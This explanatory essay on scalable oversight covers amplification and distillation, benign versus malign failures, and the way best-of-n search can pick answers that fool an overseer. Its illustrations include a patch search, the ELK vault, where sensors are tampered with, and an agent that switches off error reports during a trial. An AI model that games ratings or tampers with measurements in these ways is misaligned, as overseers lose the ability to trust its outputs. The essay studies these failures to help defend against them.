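# Search that fools an AI overseer without intent, and whether the failure is malign

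## Amplification, distillation and the two kinds of failure

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person, model, or person assisted by models that rates an AI system's outputs. Developers use the ratings to train the system and to choose which outputs to keep, and both uses rely on the assumption that highly rated outputs are good. But overseers sometimes mistakenly give a bad answer a high rating. The system may have learned to mislead its overseer, or a search through many candidate answers may have found one that looks better than it is, without any intent to mislead. It is not obvious whether such an accident is mere incompetence or one of the failures that safety researchers fear most.

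Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he published a scheme for overseeing systems more capable than any person.

### Work that people cannot judge

To train a system on a task, a developer needs a way to score its performance. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score image labelling or driving. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge how well the system is doing. A developer could in principle wait to see how things turn out, but comparing designs for a city's transit system that way would mean waiting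 ten years for each result.

Where an automatic check exists, it can verify work that is too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written out as a paper, it would fill some 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and it is close to unreadable. Nobody has to read it to know that it is right, because several independent programs had checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

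Even there, experts had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians meant by their question, because a proof checker settles only whether an argument is valid, as El Louadi (2026) points out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is in a shared library. But when OpenAI published ten machine-checked results in August 2026, El Louadi counted 218 new definitions, and four weeks later people still disputed whether the formal version of one result meant what it claimed. Plenty of mathematics also comes without a machine check. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 per cent came with some Lean code, and a sign error has already invalidated three of the rest, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean language.

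Most work outside mathematics has no such checker, and there is a lot of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for an expert to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher as saying that staff have no choice but to have one copy of the company's model read what another has written.

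People also miss errors in work well within their competence. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a panel of AI models that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked the panel's ratings caught 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the sound ratings.

Oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the effect using games between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, with both scored on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, which makes the stronger chess player roughly a ten-to-one favourite, the estimated chance of successful oversight was about 52 per cent for a debate and 10 per cent for spotting a backdoor in code, and it fell further against still stronger models. The stronger side plays to win in these games, so the figures describe an overseer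 facing an opponent.

### Building a stronger overseer

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a limited overseer can judge and steer a system more capable than itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lists amplification among the proposed solutions, alongside schemes in which AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

Amplification means making a stronger but slower decision-maker by letting a person or model consult many copies of an AI. Christiano and his co-authors use the transit designs as an example. A planner has to say which of two designs is better, but the question is too big for her, so she breaks it up. She asks one copy of the model which design would be more useful to passengers, another to compare the costs, and a third to look for risks in each plan. The question about cost splits again, into construction, maintenance and disruption during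 building. The planner then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, because she has to decide how much extra money a more reliable service is worth. The split need not be efficient, as long as it gives her a better answer than a single copy of the model would have given alone.

The planner with all her copies is slow and expensive, so the scheme has a second step. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce, or to satisfy, the slower amplified decision-maker. The new model then replaces the old copies, the planner consults those, and the cycle starts again. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* boils this down to one instruction for a computer to repeat, in which H is the human and A is the model:

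A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero searches slowly through possible continuations to find better moves than its first guess. It is then trained to make first guesses that match the search results, and the next search starts from those improved guesses. In Cotra's account, the amplified system replaces the lone human as overseer and trains the next model.

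At first the model answers at random, so the human ignores it and answers what she can by herself. The model learns to copy those simple answers. She can then give it simple sub-questions, which helps her answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. Suppose she consults two copies in each later round and every distillation is perfect. After the first round the model stands in for one person, after the second for three (herself and two copies of the previous model), after the third for seven, and after the nth for 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 people by the tenth round.

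HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. In it, a human can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano proposed it in 2016 as the best precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues showed that the cycle can run by testing it on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. In one problem, the model gets a rule for reshuffling 64 items and has to work out where one item ends up after many reshuffles. The algorithm splits this into a question about where the item is after half the reshuffles and another about where it goes from there in the other half. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It also needed far less expert input, because the algorithm had to break up only thousands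 or tens of thousands of questions, while direct training took tens of millions of worked examples.

That is quite different from the case of the planner and the transit system. The paper says its experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They also provide little evidence about mistakes of judgement, because the algorithm combines answers by a fixed rule. A persuasive wrong answer therefore has no advantage over a clumsy one, though it could with a human overseer. Later use has not provided this evidence either, since Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier lab using this kind of oversight protocol in production.

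The toy models learned by imitation. For many important applications, though, Christiano and his co-authors suspected that the amplified overseer would instead supply a reward, which the model would be trained to maximise. A model that imitates the overseer learns its ordinary mistakes, whereas training for reward can find answers that the overseer would never have produced but will rate highly, and some of those will be bad.

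According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the scheme works only if amplification and distillation each preserve alignment, so that neither step introduces a purpose the human does not share. Christiano argues by induction that a chain of such steps stays harmless throughout. In *Iterated Amplification*, he presents the scheme as an outline that can use different algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness. By robustness, he means that a model may become incompetent on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which he accepts, but does not become harmful in a more purposeful way.

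### Benign and malign failures

Christiano set out the distinction behind that tolerance in February 2018. He argued that good average performance on familiar inputs is not enough for a very powerful system, because a single failure might quickly do irreversible damage. He wanted to know which failures one could hope to rule out even in the worst case.

Christiano calls a failure benign when a system does badly because it has met something new to it and lacks the knowledge to deal with it. The system may behave erratically, or its behaviour may serve an outside attacker. He compares the effect to that of a physical or computer-security vulnerability, which creates an opening for destructive conflict but does not systematically disfavour human values. "Benign" describes the kind of failure rather than its size, so when the stakes are high enough, a benign failure may be an existential risk,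 a threat to humanity's whole future, just as human incompetence may be.

In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence "in the service of an unintended goal". Such failures systematically favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when things go wrong, to the detriment of human values. Christiano considers them an existential risk even without any other destructive technology or dangerous situation.

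There are three questions to ask about any failure: whether the system stayed competent, whether its competence served a goal nobody intended, and whether the result leans systematically against human values. A delivery robot that meets snow for the first time and drives into a ditch has lost its competence. Driving into the ditch serves no goal, and the next robot may end up on a lawn instead, so the errors don't lean systematically against human values. If a robot drives well in the snow but takes every parcel to a warehouse of its own choosing, because training left it with that aim, all three answers are reversed. The definitions don't guarantee that the answers will always change together, and Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure is not always crisp.

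The distinction between benign and malign failures matters because the research programme accepts that it will sometimes have to live with benign ones, while a single malign one is enough to break the guarantee it seeks. Christiano thinks it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures seem to him less likely, and potentially avoidable even in the worst case, and he says this narrower focus is important to his optimism. The focus makes sense because a system might misunderstand endlessly many situations and make mistakes with no common form, whereas a malign failure has to use the system's abilities, which gives investigators something to look for.

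Christiano's concrete goal is a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He thinks this is much more likely to be achievable if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model, and he hopes amplification can provide such an overseer. But because the goal depends on what the overseer would diagnose, a model could meet it while producing catastrophes that the overseer fails to recognise.

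### An AI that is trying

In April 2018 Christiano defined alignment itself in a similar way. He wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives, but not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Teaching it more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

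Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, and much current research therefore uses a working definition in which alignment means that an AI behaves as intended.

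The same bad answer can count as an alignment failure under one definition and not the other. If alignment is defined by behaviour, an answer that fools the overseer and does harm is a failure of alignment, whatever produced it. Under Christiano's definition, it depends on what the system was trying to do. That is easy to judge for the assistant with the apples, who meant well, and for a model that hides a backdoor in code to get past a reviewer, which did not. It is less clear how the definition applies when a bad answer fools the overseer but nothing was trying to fool it.

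## The case: a search that fools its overseer with no deceiver in it

An ordinary search can turn up such an answer. In a search for good answers, a generator proposes candidates, a scorer rates them, and a selection rule picks one by its rating. In the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the generator draws n candidates independently and the rule returns the one with the highest score. The overseer may score the candidates directly, or developers may train a model on the overseer's past ratings to score them.

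In a non-agentic search, no part aims to influence what the overseer believes. The search may still return a fooling answer, meaning a bad answer that the overseer rates above the good ones. "Fooling" describes the effect on the overseer and implies no intent.

### Choosing a software patch

Suppose a company runs an online service that stores documents. Before showing anyone a document, the service checks with a separate server that the person has permission to see it. When the permission server is slow to reply, the service crashes. The company has a language model write a thousand patches for the bug. The overseer, an engineer with an AI model to help her read code, gives each patch a score out of 100, and a short script installs the one with the highest score.

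Many of the drafts don't work, and score badly. Most of the rest sensibly wait a moment, ask again, and refuse the request if there is still no reply. The best of these score 90. But a few drafts wrap the permission check in code that catches any error and carries on. When the permission server fails to reply, the service now shows the document to whoever asked for it instead of crashing. The engineer reads the error handling as thorough and careful, and gives these drafts 95. The script installs one of them, and from then on any user can read any document whenever the permission server is slow.

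The engineer mistook the flaw for a strength and gave extra points to the drafts that had it, so they beat every sound draft, however many there were. If she had merely overlooked the flaw, the bad drafts would have scored about as well as the sound ones, and the script would probably have picked a sound one, since there were far more of them.

Nobody wanted to fool her. The model wrote catch-all error handlers because a lot of the code it learned from contains them. The engineer made an honest mistake, and the script only compared a thousand numbers.

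For the case to contain no deceiver, the generator must not tailor its drafts to the overseer, and nobody may have planted the error in the scorer. The selection rule must use only the scores, and no outsider may have slipped a draft into the pile. The winning draft must be an ordinary patch, not a system that goes on to pursue its own goal.

One of these conditions can easily fail while the search looks unchanged. Two experiments in *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* use equally blind best-of-n sampling but different scorers. In the first, language models use their own judgement of good reasoning to decide which attempts at mathematical reasoning to keep, and selecting too hard by that judgement can lower the share of correct reasoning. In the second, the experimenter has built an adversary into the scorer, which imitates a weaker model's judgement but slightly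 favours worse reasoning. The share of correct reasoning can then fall without the solutions looking any worse to the weaker model.

The condition on the generator is the hardest to check. Developers often train language models partly on people's ratings of their output, so a model that drafts patches may already have learned habits that reviewers like.

### Three published versions

Three well-known thought experiments in AI safety describe a search that fools its overseer in this way. They differ in how much else they involve.

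In the purest example, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that can stop even sophisticated robbers. The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. One model, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge whether the forecast pictures look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search then looks for a sequence of actions that the second model predicts people will judge to be good. Some of these sequences keep the robber out, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks just as good.

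The predictor and the model of human judgement together make up the scorer. Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining the search as brute force, with the system trying every sequence, though they add that a more interesting system would use learned shortcuts. With brute force, nothing in the vault aims at the owner's beliefs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the predictor as choosing each output only to be the best possible prediction, so on that reading it has no such aim. If it predicts only what the camera shows, its output is the same whether the diamond stays in place or a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera.

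The vault's predictor must in some sense register the tampering in order to forecast the picture once the camera no longer shows the room, so part of the system holds information that the owner lacks. In the patch search, by contrast, there may be no part that represents the error handler as a flaw. Christiano and colleagues want to extract the predictor's knowledge by asking it whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They point out that such questions are about the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Yet they also say they would like to avoid a world in which powerful AI systems are "searching for plans to fool us". For a brute-force search, that phrase accurately describes only the effect of the plans.

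Small changes to the story make it a less pure example of a search that fools its overseer without a deceiver, or remove the search altogether. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* replaces brute force with a trained planner. The planner learns to find plans for which the predicted video still shows a diamond, so training has shaped the candidate plans to suit the test. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, starts with only a diamond, some cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. Somebody else may tamper with the cameras, so the picture can still be wrong, but no search has selected for wrong pictures.

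Selection matters even more when there are several checks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) models the vault in short computer programs, as a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes that instead, so all three measurements are rightly positive. In another, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten parts of the vault's code so that the other two measurements are also positive. Three separate checks would be unlikely to fail together by accident, but a search that keeps only programs with three positive results discards every partial failure, leaving programs in which either the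 diamond is safe or all three measurements have been tampered with.

Christiano had described a more ambitious system of the same kind in March 2018, a month after he set out the distinction between benign and malign failures. He expected it to be very capable but unsafe, and he used it as a benchmark that safer designs would have to match. One model predicts what the system will observe if it takes a given sequence of actions. Another, trained on people's scores, predicts how highly they would rate a sequence of actions and observations. A tree search, like the one AlphaGo Zero uses for Go, then explores possible sequences and concentrates on the most promising ones. Two further networks guide the search.

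As the system improves, people can no longer follow the reasons for its actions and can judge only whether the predicted observations look good, which gives them a narrow view of the world. Christiano argues that it will usually be easier to control the sensor readings than to make the world as good as it looks, because the readings are less constrained. A plan might help an outside attacker corrupt a sensor, or set up a copy of the system on another server to corrupt it. Nobody has to give the system a motive for this, because a search for highly rated actions is also a search for covert attacks on the ratings if such attacks are available.

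Christiano also doesn't think it would help to have people rate whether they are still in control, which might seem easier than rating whether the outcome is good. People can tell only whether they appear to be in control. If that differs even slightly from whether they are in control, the search will favour plans that make them appear to be.

This argument needs only a strong search and imperfect ratings, so it applies even if nothing in the system intends to deceive. But the system it describes might still contain a deceiver, because the networks guiding the search could come to encode the wrong goals, along with an interest in appearing helpful as a means to them. Christiano treats this possibility as a separate problem.

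The last of the three comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, in a comment under Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Yudkowsky imagines a High-Rated Sentence Producer. A human operator rates each sentence it outputs from 1 to 100 on how good, valuable and useful the sentence seems, and the system learns to produce sentences with higher ratings. Yudkowsky sets aside the more familiar dangers by assuming that the system has no secret goals, doesn't plan beyond the current sentence and can't seize the rating button. It only optimizes each sentence for the highest rating.

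He thinks it fails anyway. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved among other people, and he expects it to roughly match other people's power to persuade. A system worth building produces sentences that people rate more highly than anything a person could write instead, so it searches harder than a person does. He concludes that the design "learns to break the operator". Ngo agreed, and took the argument as one reason to try debate between AI systems, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments.

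The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show how far past human level a search must go to reach it. Answers that fool the operator can also appear well before anything breaks the operator's judgement as a whole. The engineer's judgement was generally sound, but she was wrong about one kind of error handler.

The High-Rated Sentence Producer is a near case because it does pursue ratings, which depend entirely on what the operator thinks. It doesn't favor false beliefs, since a true sentence with the same rating would serve equally well. But it can use anything it learns about what sways the operator, whereas the model drafting the patches uses no such information.

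### From blind sampling to goal-directed output

Searches become more agent-like as more information about the overseer reaches the generator. Blind sampling, as in the patch example, is the least agent-like because the scores don't affect how the model writes later drafts.

This limits the kind of flaw that blind sampling can find. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buffer overflow, an attack in which an oversized input spills into the wrong part of a program's memory and gives the attacker control. He says that in some vulnerable systems this might not happen by accident even once before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker can work out how to do it. A thousand blind drafts may well include a careless error handler, because programmers often write them, but they will almost never include an elaborate exploit. Brute force over action sequences, as in the vault, also takes no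 account of the owner, but it has no such limit in principle. In practice, the number of sequences grows so fast with their length that no computer could try them all.

Sampling guided by a learned score is a more advanced form of search. Suppose the company trains a second model on the engineer's past ratings and uses it to score half-finished drafts, so that the generator completes only the promising ones. If she has given high ratings to catch-all error handlers, the second model will favour drafts that start to include one. Her mistake now affects which drafts the company produces, and nothing marks it as a mistake. The tree search in Christiano's benchmark also uses learned scores to decide where to search.

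In an evolutionary search with feedback, the script keeps the ten best drafts, the model writes a hundred slight variations of each, the engineer scores them, and the cycle repeats. The error handler appears in only a few of the original drafts, but those score highest, so soon nearly every draft has it. Later rounds add whatever else raises the score. One rewrite might happen to include a comment saying that the handler makes the service more reliable, and that comment will survive too. After enough rounds, the patch could look like the work of someone who had studied the engineer carefully, although every change began as a random variation and stayed because she scored the result highly.

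Something similar may happen outside computing. Yudkowsky suggests that Twitter may be selecting for memes that break people, at a far higher intensity than anything people faced even a thousand years ago. The people who write the posts have intentions, but a meme can spread because it exploits a weakness in its readers, even if nobody designed it to.

A generator that plans with an explicit model of the overseer works backwards from what the engineer trusts. It puts thorough error handling in the patch because she trusts code that has it. The vault also contains a model of human judgement, but a brute-force search uses it only to rank plans that it would have tried anyway, while a planner uses such a model to decide what to propose. A powerful High-Rated Sentence Producer would probably work like this. It would no longer be a pure example of search without a deceiver, because part of the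 search is directed at what the overseer will think. Whether that amounts to an intention to deceive her is harder to say.

A search belongs at the top of the scale if the output it selects is itself a goal-directed system, even if the search is of the simplest kind. Suppose the company asks not for a patch but for a maintenance agent, a program that will monitor and repair the service for years. The language model drafts a thousand agents, the engineer tries each one for an afternoon, and the script installs the highest scorer. One of the agents works to keep the number of reported errors low. It does very well in the trial because it has found that it can switch off the error reports. The sampling may be as blind as it was for the patches, but the company now has a system that competently pursues the wrong goal and has reason to keep the engineer from noticing.

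### Other ways to end up with the same patch

The company could have installed exactly the same faulty patch, character for character, without this kind of search.

The simplest alternative is a single honest error, in which the model writes one draft that happens to contain the catch-all handler and the engineer approves it. She makes the same misjudgement as before, but only because she was unlucky enough to get the kind of draft she misjudges. When she rates a thousand drafts and the script takes the one she rates highest, selection favours that kind of draft, so a blind spot that would rarely matter in ordinary work can decide the outcome.

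An outside attacker could also be responsible. Someone who knows that the engineer likes thorough error handling might submit the patch to read the company's documents later. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an early web search engine that looks for omelet recipes by counting how often each page uses the word "omelet". At first, its occasional errors are accidental, such as returning a page that quotes the saying about not making an omelet without breaking eggs. Once many people rely on the engine, spammers start filling their sales pages with the word. They are looking for pages that the engine will misjudge, and they can invent kinds of page that didn't exist when its designers tested the method.

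An attacker also picks a flaw for what it lets them do. A blind search returns a flaw that serves nobody in particular, though an attacker who finds it later can exploit it just as well. In that respect, the flaw resembles the security vulnerabilities to which Christiano compared benign failures.

The deceiver might instead be inside the generator. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes the search that trains a neural network from any search the network performs when it runs. Training adjusts an image classifier until it makes few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't search for anything. Other networks can run a planning algorithm, predicting the results of possible plans and looking for those that lead to a desired outcome. The paper's example is TreeQN, a game-playing system designed to perform a tree search as part of its calculations. The concern is that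 training might produce a planner its designers didn't intend, with a goal they didn't choose.

Suppose this had happened to the model that drafts the patches, and that it had come to pursue the acceptance of its own code. It would then include the error handler because the handler persuades the engineer. The company's script and the engineer's scores would be the same as before. Anyone who inspected the script would find a harmless best-of-n search, because the planning would happen inside the model that drafts the patches.

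Training can also bias a model towards answers that fool reviewers without making it a planner. Suppose that developers trained the model on reviewers' ratings, and that the reviewers shared the engineer's weakness for catch-all handlers. Drafts with these handlers received higher ratings, so training strengthened whatever in the network produced them. The finished model writes them out of habit, without planning to or modelling the reviewer. The training was itself a search, in which the model produced drafts and the reviewers' ratings selected among them. Distillation by reward works in the same way. An engineer who asks such a model for a single draft does not avoid the risks of selection, because the draft already reflects thousands of earlier choices by people who made the same mistake.

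## Why selecting the best-rated answer also selects the overseer's errors

Selection favours answers that the overseer overrates, even when her mistakes are honest and random. A little algebra shows why. Call an answer's true quality V and the score she gives it U. The difference, D, is her error, which is positive when she overrates the answer and negative when she underrates it:

U = V + D

An answer can score highly because it is good, because the overseer overrated it, or both. Choosing the answer with the highest U therefore favours both high V and high D, since U is their sum. How much of each the chosen answer has depends on how quality and error vary across the candidates. In some cases the chosen answer is only slightly worse than its score suggests, while in others a large enough search almost always returns a disastrous one.

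### Errors that follow a bell curve

In the mildest case, quality and error are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Independence means the overseer is no more likely to overrate bad answers than good ones. If both have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, each supplies half of the score on average, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

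If the error varies more than the quality does, it supplies a larger share. For independent Gaussians, the score divides in proportion to the variances:

expected V = U × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(D))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the overseer's error has a variance of 10, an answer that scores 11 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 10. It is still better on average than a random draft, which has an expected quality of 0.

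In best-of-n sampling, the expected top score rises with the number of candidates. When quality and error both have variance 1, the scores have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 independent Gaussian draws lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. On average, quality and error each contribute half of that, about 2.3. A perfect overseer would have picked the best candidate, with an expected quality of about 3.2.

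| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gains shrink because extreme values of a Gaussian are rare. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws is never more than √(2 log n), which grows very slowly. (All logarithms here are natural.) Under these assumptions, though, a larger search always raises the expected quality at least slightly, and the top-rated answer is always the best choice.

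The top-rated draft can still be bad. With an error variance of 10, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has an expected score of about 10.8 and an expected quality of about 1, and roughly 15 per cent of the time it is worse than an average draft. So random noise alone can produce an answer that fools the overseer, though in this case more search makes that less likely.

### The optimizer's curse

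Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its quality the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. In their simplest example, three options are all worth nothing, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 such options, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

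The curse weakens as the true values move apart, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate too. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in the original paper that had made the curse appear to weaken faster than it does. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

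In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision-maker starts with a view of how good such options usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. The formula above does this when it turns a score of 3 into an expected quality of 1.5. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the same option still wins.

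The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds.

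To use this remedy, an overseer has to know which of her ratings are unreliable. The engineer in the patch example could have lowered the scores she gave to unfamiliar kinds of code, but that wouldn't have helped with the catch-all error handler, which looked to her like ordinary good practice.

### Rare errors that beat every good answer

Suppose the engineer learns to distrust catch-all handlers and now judges almost every patch perfectly. One draft in 100,000, however, contains a subtler flaw that she mistakes for a strength, and she rates such a draft above every sound one. The script then returns a fooling answer whenever the pile contains at least one. If p is the probability that a single draft has the flaw, the chance of this is

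1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling the overseer, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent with 1,000 drafts, 63 per cent with 100,000, and over 99.9 per cent with 1,000,000.

To see how this affects the average result, suppose the quality of sound patches follows a bell curve with variance 1, and installing a flawed patch counts as a quality of −100.

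| Drafts | Chance of installing a flawed patch | Average quality when the winner is sound | Average quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | −6.0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −62 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 4.9 | −100 |

At first a larger search helps, because it finds better patches and is still very unlikely to turn up a flawed one. Somewhere between 100 and 10,000 drafts, enlarging the search starts to do more harm than good. The company would see no sign of this in the engineer's scores, which keep rising throughout. A trial run with a few hundred drafts probably wouldn't reveal it either, since the trial would probably contain no flawed patch, and if it did, the engineer would rate that patch highly.

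An overseer's average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose her ratings have a root-mean-square error of only 1 point out of 100. She might be about a point out on every draft, or she might be exactly right on 9,999 drafts in every 10,000 and 100 points out on the other one. In the second case, a search through 10,000 drafts has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that she misrates by 100 points.

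A search can look better by its own measure while its results get worse. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares two measures of best-of-n sampling. The win rate, the chance that the selected answer scores at least as well as a fresh draft, is n/(n + 1), or 99.9 per cent for 1,000 candidates. Regret, the shortfall in true quality, can grow roughly in proportion to the square root of n. The win rate is calculated from the same faulty scores used to choose the answer, so it rises whether or not the answers improve.

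Bad answers can also win when the overseer has no single large blind spot but rates them less consistently than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. A single answer is correct half the time, and selecting the better-rated of two raises that to 59 per cent. But the best-rated of 1,000 is correct less than 1 per cent of the time, even though the overseer rates correct answers higher on average, because nearly all of the very high scores belong to incorrect answers.

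### How far selection can shift the odds

The damage blind sampling can do has a limit, because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw from the generator. Best-of-n can return an output only if the generator drew it at least once, and the chance of that in n draws is at most n times the chance in one. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all those that fool the overseer.

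The bound also follows from an exact formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assume that no two outputs tie. Let F be the chance that a single draft scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference F − F⁻ is the generator's own probability of writing that output. Best-of-n returns it with probability

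Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

which is never more than n times F − F⁻. For a rare output at the very top of the scores, it is almost exactly n times as much. If the overseer rates rare fooling answers above everything else, those are the outputs whose odds rise by the full factor of n.

Researchers often measure selection pressure by a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To work it out for best-of-n, rank the generator's outputs from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest). Selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor, over the outputs that win, is

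log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 12.8 for a million. Many papers quote the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the generator rarely writes the same output twice. If the generator has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because even an endless search can only make the better-rated output certain.

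The risk can be large even when the divergence is small. If the generator writes an answer once in 100,000 drafts, raising its probability to 1 per cent while leaving everything else in proportion makes it a thousand times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.06.

The factor-of-n bound also assumes independent drafts from a fixed generator, which an evolutionary search does not use. Suppose a dangerous patch needs three unusual changes, each of which appears independently in one draft in 1,000. All three appear together in one draft in a billion, so 15,000 independent drafts have about a 0.0015 per cent chance of including such a patch. Now suppose that each change raises the engineer's score by itself, and that the company runs three rounds of 5,000 drafts, starting each round from the previous winner. The search then has about a 98 per cent chance of collecting all three changes.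 Both searches produce 15,000 candidates, so the number of candidates is useful for comparing selection pressure only between searches of the same kind.

### A rule with a bounded cost

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule around this sort of bound. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 per cent.

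Picking at random from the top fraction q of actions in a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm can't rise by more than the same factor. MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10 per cent does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times as much.

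Suppose the flaw found in one draft in 100,000 would cost the company $10 million. Installing a random draft has an expected cost of $100 from that flaw. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent makes the flaw at most 100 times as likely, which raises the expected cost to at most $10,000. Taking the best of 100 drafts has the same limit, and a comment under *Explained Simply* describes this best-of-n rule as simpler and almost as good.

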